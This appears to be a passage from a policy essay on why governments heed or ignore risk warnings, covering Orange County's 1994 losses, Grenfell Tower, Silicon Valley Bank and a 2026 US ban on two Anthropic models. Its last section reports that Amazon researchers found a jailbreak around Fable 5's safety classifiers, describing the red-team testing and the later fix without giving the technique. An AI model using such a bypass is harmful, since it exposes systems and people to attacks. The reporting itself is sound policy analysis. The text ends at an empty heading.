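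Robert Citron had been the county's elected treasurer since the early 1970s. By 1994 he managed a pool of about $7.5 billion for the county and nearly 200 cities, school districts and other local agencies. State law required the school districts to keep their money in the pool, but many other members had joined because it paid more than California's fund for local governments. Some members even borrowed money to invest more. Limits on property tax made the income especially welcome, since it paid for services that voters would otherwise have had to fund or give up.

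Citron got the extra return by borrowing. He bought bonds, pledged them as collateral for short-term loans, and used the loans to buy more bonds, until he held more than $20 billion of securities, or about $2.70 for each dollar deposited. Suppose the bonds yield 5% and the loans cost 3%. Each dollar deposited earns 5 cents, and the $1.70 borrowed against it earns the 2-point difference, or 3.4 cents, for a total return of 8.4%. If the cost of the loans rises to 5.5%, the borrowed money loses half a point and the total return drops to about 4.2%, less than the 5% the bonds would earn without borrowing.

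The bonds also lose market value when interest rates rise. The finance professor Philippe Jorion later reconstructed the loss with simple arithmetic. Citron's bonds lost about 2.7% of their value for each percentage point that rates rose, and borrowing increased that loss to roughly 7.4% of the deposits. Rates on such bonds rose by about three points in 1994, so the expected loss was around 22% of the $7.5 billion in deposits, or nearly $1.7 billion. The actual loss was $1.64 billion.

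So the danger could be calculated in advance, even though the rise in rates could not be predicted. The Federal Reserve began raising its rate in February 1994. That spring John Moorlach, an accountant running against Citron for treasurer, told voters and the county's governing board that Citron was gambling on low interest rates with borrowed money, and that the pool had already lost more than $1 billion on paper. Citron's supporters took the warning for campaign talk. When asked the year before how he knew that rates would not rise, Citron had reportedly answered, "I am one of the largest investors in America. I know these things." He won the June election with about three-fifths of the vote.

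Orange County filed for bankruptcy on 6 December, after lenders began refusing to renew their loans. It was then the largest bankruptcy by an American local government. Citron pleaded guilty to felony charges, and in 1995 the county appointed Moorlach to Citron's former job.

Moorlach had an obvious motive to criticize his opponent, as Markopolos did when he complained about Madoff. It is reasonable to discount what a candidate says about his opponent, but anyone able to do Jorion's multiplication could have tested this claim, and the governing board could have hired someone to do it for very little money.

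Acting on the answer would have cost much more. By the spring of 1994, getting out meant selling bonds at a loss of perhaps $1 billion, in an election year, and cutting a budget that depended heavily on the income. Getting out would have cost far less in 1992, but returns were excellent then. High returns look like evidence against a warning while they last, and by the time they stop, much of the loss has already happened.

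Interest rates fell again in 1995, and an owner who had been able to keep the bonds would have regained much of the money. English councils got their money back largely because they could wait, but Orange County couldn't because its lenders wanted repayment.

### Returns from AI

A government that counts on AI for economic growth, investment or military advantage is more like Orange County than Kent. When it heeds a warning about a model, it gives up something ministers have promised and voters can see, such as a new data centre or a lead over a rival. The harm it avoids is uncertain, and nobody will see it if the precaution works.

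Refusing to act can still be the right decision, because the returns may be very large. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost a country £500 million and halve the chance of a £20 billion harm. Halving the chance of that harm is worth £10 billion times its probability, so the delay breaks even at a probability of 5%. A government that lets the model go ahead at 2% is following the cost-loss rule, while one that does so at 20% is chasing yield. Outsiders can't tell these decisions apart unless the government discloses its numbers.

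National governments will also tend to set the threshold too high. If a model made in one country causes harm in fifty, most of the loss falls on people who can't vote there, while most of the return stays at home. Competition adds to this, because a government that expects a rival to release a similar model anyway will think, sometimes correctly, that it is giving up the return for little safety.

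If the same pattern holds for AI, governments will act fairly readily on an evaluation when they have to give up little of the return, and slowly when they have to give up a lot. If a test shows that a model is good at breaking into computer systems, officials will probably tell hospitals and banks to fix their software well before they ask the developer to hold the model back. They will also find it easier to restrict a foreign company's model than one from a domestic company whose investment they have been celebrating. The clearest evidence against this would be a government that delayed a model from such a domestic company because of a test result, said publicly what it was giving up, and kept the delay in place after the company objected.

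## Who must answer: Grenfell Tower and Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2013 a coroner recommended that the British government clarify its fire safety guidance on the outside walls of buildings, which would have meant rewriting only a few paragraphs. Officials had still not clarified it on 14 June 2017, when a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread across the combustible panels on its walls and killed 72 people.

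The responsible department, then called the Department for Communities and Local Government, wrote the guidance, had the power to change it, and employed a specialist in the subject. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), which sat for 312 days in its second phase, reconstructed from emails, minutes and ministers' papers why nothing changed. The last of the five steps explains much of this, because nobody had to answer for leaving the guidance as it was.

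### What the department knew about cladding

The panels on Grenfell Tower had a layer of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin aluminium sheets. The guidance, Approved Document B, recommended a "Class 0" surface on the outside of buildings over 18 metres tall. Class 0 rates how well a surface resists the spread of flame, not whether the material underneath burns, so a plastic-filled panel could get the rating.

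In 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that did fire research for the department, ran a large-scale fire test on a wall with similar panels. The test showed that products with a Class 0 surface could perform very badly in a fire, but the results were not published for many years.

The 2006 edition of the guidance added that insulation and "filler" materials in the walls of tall buildings should be of limited combustibility. Brian Martin, the department's principal specialist, took "filler" to include the plastic core of a panel. On that reading, the guidance would have ruled out the kind of panel later used on Grenfell. But the word appeared under a heading about insulation. David Metcalfe of the Centre for Window and Cladding Technology, an industry body, told the inquiry that he couldn't recall speaking to any construction professional who thought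 the paragraph covered anything but insulation.

So when Martin saw videos of towers burning in France and Dubai in 2012, he was not worried about Britain. He called the French video "pretty alarming", but after the Dubai fire he thought the same could not happen in Britain because builders there were following the guidance. The department received other warnings before and after that.

| Date | The warning | The response |
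|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | BRE told Martin that panels from Lakanal House, a block where six people had died, shed burning embers when tested | Officials sought no further advice |
| December 2009 | The head of the London Fire Brigade asked the government to tell housing providers to check their panels | Officials reminded councils of the guidance, but did not ask them to check |
| February 2014 | A façade consultant wrote that major developers and contractors were ignoring the fire rules | Martin decided within 20 minutes not to pursue it |
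| July 2014 | Specialists at an industry meeting called plastic-cored aluminium panels "the normal material" and found the guidance unclear | Martin read the minutes and did not tell his managers |
| March 2014 to April 2017 | A group of MPs sent at least 14 letters about fire safety | Ministers replied, but the guidance stayed the same |

The inquiry concluded that the department could have discovered by July 2014 that these panels were widely used, and that Martin could not have doubted it after early 2016. The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower finished in mid-2016.

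Most of these warnings survive in documents written before the fire, which are the right kind of evidence for judging the officials. The November 2009 warning is weaker evidence because BRE gave it informally and not in writing, so the inquiry relied on a BRE scientist's later recollection. The table also makes the warnings stand out more than they would have at the time, because it leaves out everything else that reached a busy team in those years. Any one of these messages might have looked like a quibble about wording.

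But the cheapest response would have cost very little. The department could have explained the paragraph in the frequently asked questions on its website, as someone suggested at the July 2014 meeting. It sometimes published those answers without any formal review. Suppose this would have cost £100,000 in staff time and had a one in ten chance of preventing a fire that killed 72 people. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use, the cost-loss rule justifies it whenever the chance of such a fire is above 0.7%. This calculation leaves out what builders would have paid for safer panels, but also the harm to the injured and bereaved and the cost of replacing cladding all over the country.

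### What happened to the coroner's recommendations

Lakanal House, in south London, burned in July 2009. The flames spread across the outside of the building and, unusually, downwards. BRE began an investigation for the department. Eleven days after the fire, Martin told an outside expert that he saw no need to change the guidance, and by the end of the month the department had stopped BRE's work. Officials reasoned that the police and the fire brigade were already investigating. But they could at most establish whether someone had broken the rules, which left nobody to examine whether the rules were good enough.

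When the inquests ended in March 2013, the coroner recommended that the guidance explain clearly how to stop fire spreading over outside walls, use language non-specialists could understand, and help people who refurbish older blocks. The law required the Secretary of State, Eric Pickles, to reply, and he did within eight weeks. He promised a new edition of the guidance for 2016 or 2017 but didn't say which of her recommendations he accepted.

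Officials had given ministers a poor account of what she wanted. Their paper attached her letter but did not summarise the recommendations, and it attributed her criticism to an expert witness who had confused the court. It also warned that a full review of the guidance would disrupt the construction industry, though she had not asked for one. Martin accepted at the inquiry that her main request was narrow, but officials never offered ministers the option of acting quickly on that request alone.

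People in the department later disagreed about what it had promised. Pickles thought he had accepted the first recommendation. In June 2014 Martin told a junior minister in writing that the department had rejected it. Bob Ledsome, the deputy director in charge, told the inquiry that the department had neither absolutely accepted nor absolutely rejected it.

Then the dates began to move.

| When | What officials planned |
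|---|---|
| May 2013 | A new edition in 2016 or 2017 |
| March 2015 | Work on the fire safety rules throughout 2018 |
| September 2015 | Simpler guidance by October 2017 and technical changes by October 2019 |
| April 2016 | Revised guidance by mid-2018 and revised regulations in 2019 |

At the time of the Grenfell fire the department had not yet published the discussion paper that was supposed to start the process.

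Nobody at the top of the department was keeping track of coroners' recommendations, and it had no system for recording them or what it had done in response. Three secretaries of state and four junior ministers served between 2013 and 2017. Stephen Williams, the second of the junior ministers, did not believe he had ever read the coroner's letter. His successor, James Wharton, got an introductory briefing that included a picture of the Lakanal House fire but apparently no discussion of it. Gavin Barwell, who came next, apparently never saw the letter. Melanie Dawes, the department's most senior civil servant from 2015, had not heard of Lakanal House.

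Some officials also seem to have resented the coroner. Inside Housing, a trade magazine, reported that a senior official had said the government did not need to "kiss the backside" of the coroner. The inquiry found that some officials treated her with disdain.

### Officials did have to answer for new rules

The government that took office in 2010 wanted fewer regulations. Under a policy that began in January 2011, a department could introduce a new regulation only if it cut another of equal cost. From 2013 the cuts had to save twice what the new regulation cost, and from 2016 three times as much. In April 2011 the prime minister, David Cameron, told ministers that they were personally accountable for how many regulations their departments had.

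The policy counted guidance as regulation if ignoring it could bring someone into conflict with the law. Officials believed even a clearer version of the fire guidance would count as a cost, because builders would have to spend time reading it. So they planned to include the rewrite in a much larger review, where savings elsewhere could offset that cost. This made the work easier to justify to ministers but much slower.

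The former ministers remembered it differently. Pickles told the inquiry that it would have been "ludicrous" to apply the policy to building regulations. The inquiry did not accept his evidence, partly because he had written to colleagues seeking clearance under the policy for changes to those regulations. Wharton argued that a clearer document would have reduced the burden of regulation. That is a reasonable argument, and it might have succeeded if officials had made it. But they never asked for an exemption on safety grounds, and the inquiry said nobody can know whether they would have got one.

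I would not let the policy carry all the blame, and neither did the inquiry.

Officials stopped the Lakanal House investigation in July 2009, ten months before that government took office. No rule about regulations prevented Martin from answering a consultant's email. Staff shortages also mattered. The team had 14 construction professionals in 2006 and five technical specialists in 2015.

After the fire, ministers banned panels with a plain polyethylene core from buildings of any height, and most combustible materials from the outside walls of buildings over 18 metres. In its formal response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), the UK government set out how it would implement the inquiry's 58 recommendations, nine of which it accepted only in principle. Its *Progress report May 2026* (2026) still gave an expected completion date for each one, and warned that these dates might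 change. Some recommendations from the inquiry's first report, of October 2019, were also outstanding nearly nine years after the fire.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The office involved in Grenfell was small and neglected. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has far more money, staff and legal power, but it also saw a disaster coming and did too little.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, as Orange County's had in 1994. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced a loss on bonds it had sold, customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, could inspect its books and order it to fix problems.

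Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results of a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they found.

They had found plenty. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. A finding is a formal demand that a bank correct something, so by this measure the Fed had read the bank fairly well. It was much slower to escalate:

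- Examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding about it until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating as well, and it failed before they had done so.
- Staff spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to improving its risk management. The bank failed before they delivered it.

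Barr's team gave several reasons. Supervisors kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus when they already had enough to act on. A 2018 law, and the Fed's own rules for applying it, had relaxed requirements for midsize banks. The attitude to supervision had also changed, and staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. Their situation seems similar to that of the officials who worked on the fire guidance.

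Critics objected that the Fed was shifting the blame. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, agreed that the bank's managers and its supervisors had both failed, but thought the third cause was inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises, not the 2018 reform. The blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the conclusions about a changed attitude the most interesting and the most nebulous in the review.

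The objection has some force. The evidence for a change in attitude comes mostly from what staff remembered after the failure, when they had good reason to prefer that explanation. Barr had also taken office in July 2022, so the policies he criticised were his predecessor's, but almost all of the seven months spent on the unfinished agreement came after he arrived. But interest rates rose for every bank and most survived, so the rate rises explain when this bank failed better than why.

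The claim about the rules is easier to test. The reviewers estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have had about 9% less in easily sold assets than the older rules required. The shortfall would have given supervisors, who already had 31 open findings, one more warning, but it might have achieved little unless it forced somebody to act. GAO, the congressional auditor, later found that the Fed's procedures often lacked clear, measurable criteria for when examiners should escalate.

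The Fed also shared supervision of the bank with California's financial regulator. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) covers the reports that both agencies published on their own performance. A supervisor who wanted to punish the bank had to prove the case to colleagues, and probably to the bank's lawyers, but could wait another month without having to justify the delay to anyone.

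### What voters reward

Elected politicians oversee both bodies, and there is some evidence about what they gain from preventing a disaster. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there on natural disasters in the three years before each election. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. It removes nationwide swings and measures changes within each county, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican does not distort the result.

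When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, which may be partly because people value money they receive themselves.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated how much each dollar spent on preparedness saved. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms was associated with 0.105% less disaster damage in the next term. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending was about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within a single term. Adding the savings in later terms, and allowing for interest at 4% a year and for defences that wear out at 6% a year, they estimated a total saving of about $15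 per dollar.

The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13 for the first term alone. It is also an average, and the next project would probably return less than the best ones already built. But even the low end is more than a dollar. Over those two decades, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million on preparedness.

Not everyone agrees that voters are this short-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who concluded that voters are more interested in paying for preparedness than legislators think. Both findings could be true, since people may favour preparedness without voting on it. And if legislators wrongly believe that voters don't care about preparedness, they will still neglect it.

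Healy and Malhotra also describe a possible exception. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave selected communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters, with a good deal of local involvement. The governing party's vote rose 1.9 points more in those counties than elsewhere, though they warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. Voters may reward preparation that they can see, but they would not have noticed a clearer paragraph in Approved Document B.

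### Avoiding blame

Blame avoidance is the more useful idea for understanding Brian Martin and the Fed's bank examiners, who did not need votes. In a 1986 article, the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular things than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The ways he listed to avoid blame include keeping a question off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else and finding a scapegoat.

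Weaver wrote about politicians, but appointed officials do these things too. The paper on the coroner's letter blamed an expert witness for the coroner's criticism. Much of it was about a scheme for certifying window installers, which she had not criticised. At the inquiry, Pickles in turn blamed officials for making "political assumptions" about his policy.

Fear of blame can also lead officials to act. In 1976 it helped push the CDC into a national vaccination campaign against swine flu, because everybody knew whose fault it would be if a pandemic came and there was no vaccine. The blame for doing nothing about cladding would have fallen on officials, ministers, BRE, manufacturers, builders and the council together, so each could expect a small share. Anyone who proposed a costly new rule in 2014 would have had to defend it alone.

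### How a warning becomes someone else's business

Many people in the Grenfell record had an honest reason to think that a question was somebody else's responsibility. The department left the Lakanal House fire to the police. BRE knew that the government did not want more regulation, and from 2012 its contract barred it from recommending changes to the rules. It kept quiet, and officials took its bland reports as reassurance. Martin told the inquiry that his department was working on future standards and did not consider existing buildings part of its job. Officials advised councils that had doubts to ask their local building inspectors, who were working from the same unclear guidance.

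The suggestion to publish a short clarification in July 2014 lapsed in the same way. Sarah Colwell, a BRE scientist, agreed to raise it with Martin. She tried to draft something but never sent it to him. He did not ask about it, and then he forgot.

Someone investigating a case like this, or trying to prevent one, can look for a few things in the documents:

- Write the question in one sentence, such as "Are these panels safe on tall buildings?", and look for the document that gives it to a particular person. If there isn't one, nobody owns the question.
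- When an office stops work because another is dealing with the matter, read the other office's instructions. The police were never going to decide whether the guidance was any good.
- Ask several people separately what was decided. Three different answers, as with the coroner's first recommendation, suggest that nobody ever had to report on it.
- Look at what new ministers and managers were told when they arrived. A commitment that drops out of the handover notes has probably lost its owner.
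- Check who had to approve each change to a deadline. If dates slipped and no one had to explain, the deadline was only a hope.

Putting a named official in charge of a subject isn't enough by itself. Everyone in the department knew that Approved Document B was Martin's subject. The inquiry thought this was part of the problem, because colleagues deferred to him, nobody properly reviewed his work, and his pride in the document made him defensive about it. His superiors rarely asked him to account for his work and could not easily judge his answers.

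### What this predicts for AI

Hiring more experts and passing stronger laws, the usual proposals for making governments heed AI evaluations, will probably not be enough if no named person has to answer for doing nothing. The Fed had both expertise and legal power, but after more than seven months it still had not finished a letter to a failing bank.

Responsibility for acting on AI warnings is easy to pass to someone else. A finding that a model can help someone break into computer networks could fall to the technology ministry, the security ministry, the regulators of the banks and hospitals at risk, or the testers themselves. If no particular person has to decide what to do, officials will probably thank the testers, ask for more tests and add the question to a wider review. Outsiders can check for this early by asking the government who will have to explain if nothing has been done in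 six months. If it can't name anyone, they should expect little action.

An official who alone must answer for missed dangers, but never for unnecessary restrictions, has a reason to restrict harmless models. It would be better to make the same person explain the decision whether they restrict a model or not.

The prediction would be wrong if a government restricted a dangerous model within weeks of a test result, even though no one had been made responsible for the decision beforehand. This is most likely when the finding goes directly to a head of government who takes a personal interest in it.

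## The US government and the warnings about Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable AI models, three days after their release. The cases of Grenfell Tower and Silicon Valley Bank would have suggested a long delay, because nobody in Washington had clear responsibility for acting on warnings about AI, the government's legal power to do so was doubtful, and investors had just valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The warning that seems to have prompted the ban was a telephone call from the head of another company, although the government had already tested one of the models itself.

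### Mythos and the contest over testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company said the model was too dangerous to release publicly. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 American technology and finance firms so they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic added about 40 more after consulting US security agencies.

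This warning came from the model's own developer, and it changed the government's position faster than any official test had. President Trump had promised on his first day to free AI from government constraints. When his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the testing centre in 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). By early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led the response to Mythos, largely because he feared what such attacks could do to banks.

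CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was the obvious office to do the testing. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it. The White House removed him after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him.

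On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before and after release, and that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). A few days later the announcement disappeared from CAISI's website. *'It feels like early COVID'* (Gold, CNN) reports that the White House had asked for the deletion because the page would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings, though it continued testing models.

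Several parts of the government wanted the work. Some officials favoured the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks. Others said only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way. Meanwhile, Trump postponed the executive order, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

### The executive order of 2 June

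Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, developers of the most capable models may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier, longer version reportedly set the limit at 90 days, but lobbyists got it reduced, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". According to a summary by the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) in a letter to the White House, the NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI was not one of the three agencies. The order also ruled out any mandatory licence for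 new models.

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, 9 June.

### From a telephone call to a ban

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for everyone, and its main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that seem to seek help with an attack. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests as well.

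That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a *jailbreak*) and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's.

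The government and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official said the government spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

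Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it needs a licence for certain exports. The department sends such letters fairly often to firms that sell chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

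Officials probably expected that, since they had already asked for the models to be taken down altogether. The legal basis was weak. Users reach these models over the internet, and export control specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote access (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Officials who wanted a result acted before they had a firm legal basis, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year.

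### What officials were worried about

Froman gives three explanations for the ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* and doubts that anyone will ever know which one was decisive.

Officials most often gave the flaw itself as their explanation. They told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do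 the same.

Under the cost-loss rule, whether the ban was justified depends almost entirely on the disputed question of whether attackers could get the same help from other models. Suppose that taking Fable 5 offline cost $200 million and that an attack carried out with its help would cost $10 billion. If the ban would prevent 80% of that expected loss, it was worthwhile if the probability of an attack was above 2.5%. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the ban might prevent only 1% of the loss. The break-even probability would then be 200%, so no probability could justify the ban.

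The public evidence favours Anthropic. The company named the models it had compared, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it, while the government published nothing. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had the most to lose.

Another explanation is that Anthropic had shared Mythos too widely. It had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, which officials approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named, denied any link with China.

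This explanation fits the documents better than the flaw does. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The third possibility is the quarrel with the Pentagon over Claude's military uses. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had often clashed with Anthropic, denied any connection and said the administration had acted reluctantly (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon* (2026)). His denial is partly supported by the White House's request two weeks later that OpenAI, a company it was on good terms with, also hold back a model. But Jassy had warned about every leading developer, and only Anthropic got a letter.

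The three explanations are compatible. Most likely, the NSA already wanted controls because of the foreign partners, the quarrel had left Anthropic with little goodwill, and Amazon's finding gave officials a concrete reason to act that week.

### The charge of recklessness

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls. The government had told the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order, and officials felt that the company dismissed their concerns. The same official said the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort.

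A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this, saying that there was no retreat, that Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Publicly, Anthropic objected to the standard of recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts.

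The accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor and evidently said so, and officials who believed it was serious could easily have taken that as a refusal. Anthropic also knew something about the flaw, because Amazon had already sent it the finding, though perhaps nobody told it at first that this was the threat in question. A company can hardly investigate a flaw and argue about it in 90 minutes, though it can switch a model off in that time.

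The ban also hurt people the government wanted to protect. Companies that had been using Mythos to repair their systems lost access to it. The NSA also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The European Union had received an offer of access only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation.

### What CAISI's tests contributed

Four signals about these models reached the government between April and June, and only two of them were formal evaluations.

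| When | What reached officials | Kind of signal | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too dangerous to release | A developer's account of its own model | Began planning to review new models before release |
| Before 9 June | Tests of Fable 5's safeguards with US and British government testers | Formal evaluation | Let the release go ahead |
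| 11 June | Jassy's call about Amazon's finding | Informal report of a company's test | Restricted both models the next day |
| Late June | CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards | Formal evaluation | Withdrew the controls on 30 June |

Before the release, Anthropic, outside organisations and the two governments spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had then approved the release. CAISI seems to have tested the model again days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. Politico listed Lutnick, Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and three White House staff among the officials who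 weighed in, but not Fall.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, disputed this before a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. Asked whether his own bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global (2026)). He also said the other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

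Kessler may have been partly right, since CAISI's measurements of the model's capabilities may well have convinced officials that it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But officials already knew this when they allowed the release, and the main thing that changed between 9 and 12 June was the news from Amazon. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's own results were a reason to leave Fable 5 online.

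CAISI's role in restoring the models is clearer. From Monday 15 June, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic's staff in Washington. The talks stalled the next day, and the company then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, pointing to "significant progress" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation by Kessler's bureau of the risks that the models "now" presented (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Kessler told Congress that such assessments happen at CAISI, so CAISI's tests probably supplied part of that evaluation.

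Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were pressing the Commerce Department to restore access. Some users got Mythos 5 back before anyone got Fable 5, so the new classifier for Fable 5 cannot be the whole reason access was restored. The tests may mainly have given both sides a respectable way to end the dispute.

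Officials had told CAISI, a government tester, not to publish. Its verdict on the safeguards became public only because Anthropic, whose product it had tested, reported it.

### Why a telephone call got further than the tests

The US government acted within about a day of an informal signal, and there is little sign that its decision to restrict the models depended on formal evaluation. This counts against the prediction that officials will stall when no particular person is accountable for inaction. Bessent was not formally in charge of AI testing, but he had worried about Mythos since April, and as treasury secretary he could expect much of the blame if an attack brought down a bank.

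Jassy was also an unusually credible messenger. An SEC examiner had discounted Harry Markopolos's complaint about Madoff partly because Markopolos might profit from it. Jassy, by contrast, was passing on bad news about a company in which his own, Amazon, had invested at least $13 billion. Bessent could see that without understanding the jailbreak. This fits the idea that officials who can't evaluate a test themselves rely on the credibility of the person reporting it.

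CAISI had less to work with. No score it could report required anyone to act, and its director had been in the job for about seven weeks. Governments also had no agreed way of telling a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skilled work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, someone could have scored Amazon's finding on 11 June. By Anthropic's account, it would have scored low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same things.

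Officials who decide in a day have no time to ask the people who have tested the model, and will sometimes ban the wrong one. A ban made that quickly may also make the next tester more careful about whom to tell. Amazon lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, and an engineer there told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

### A small centre with little authority

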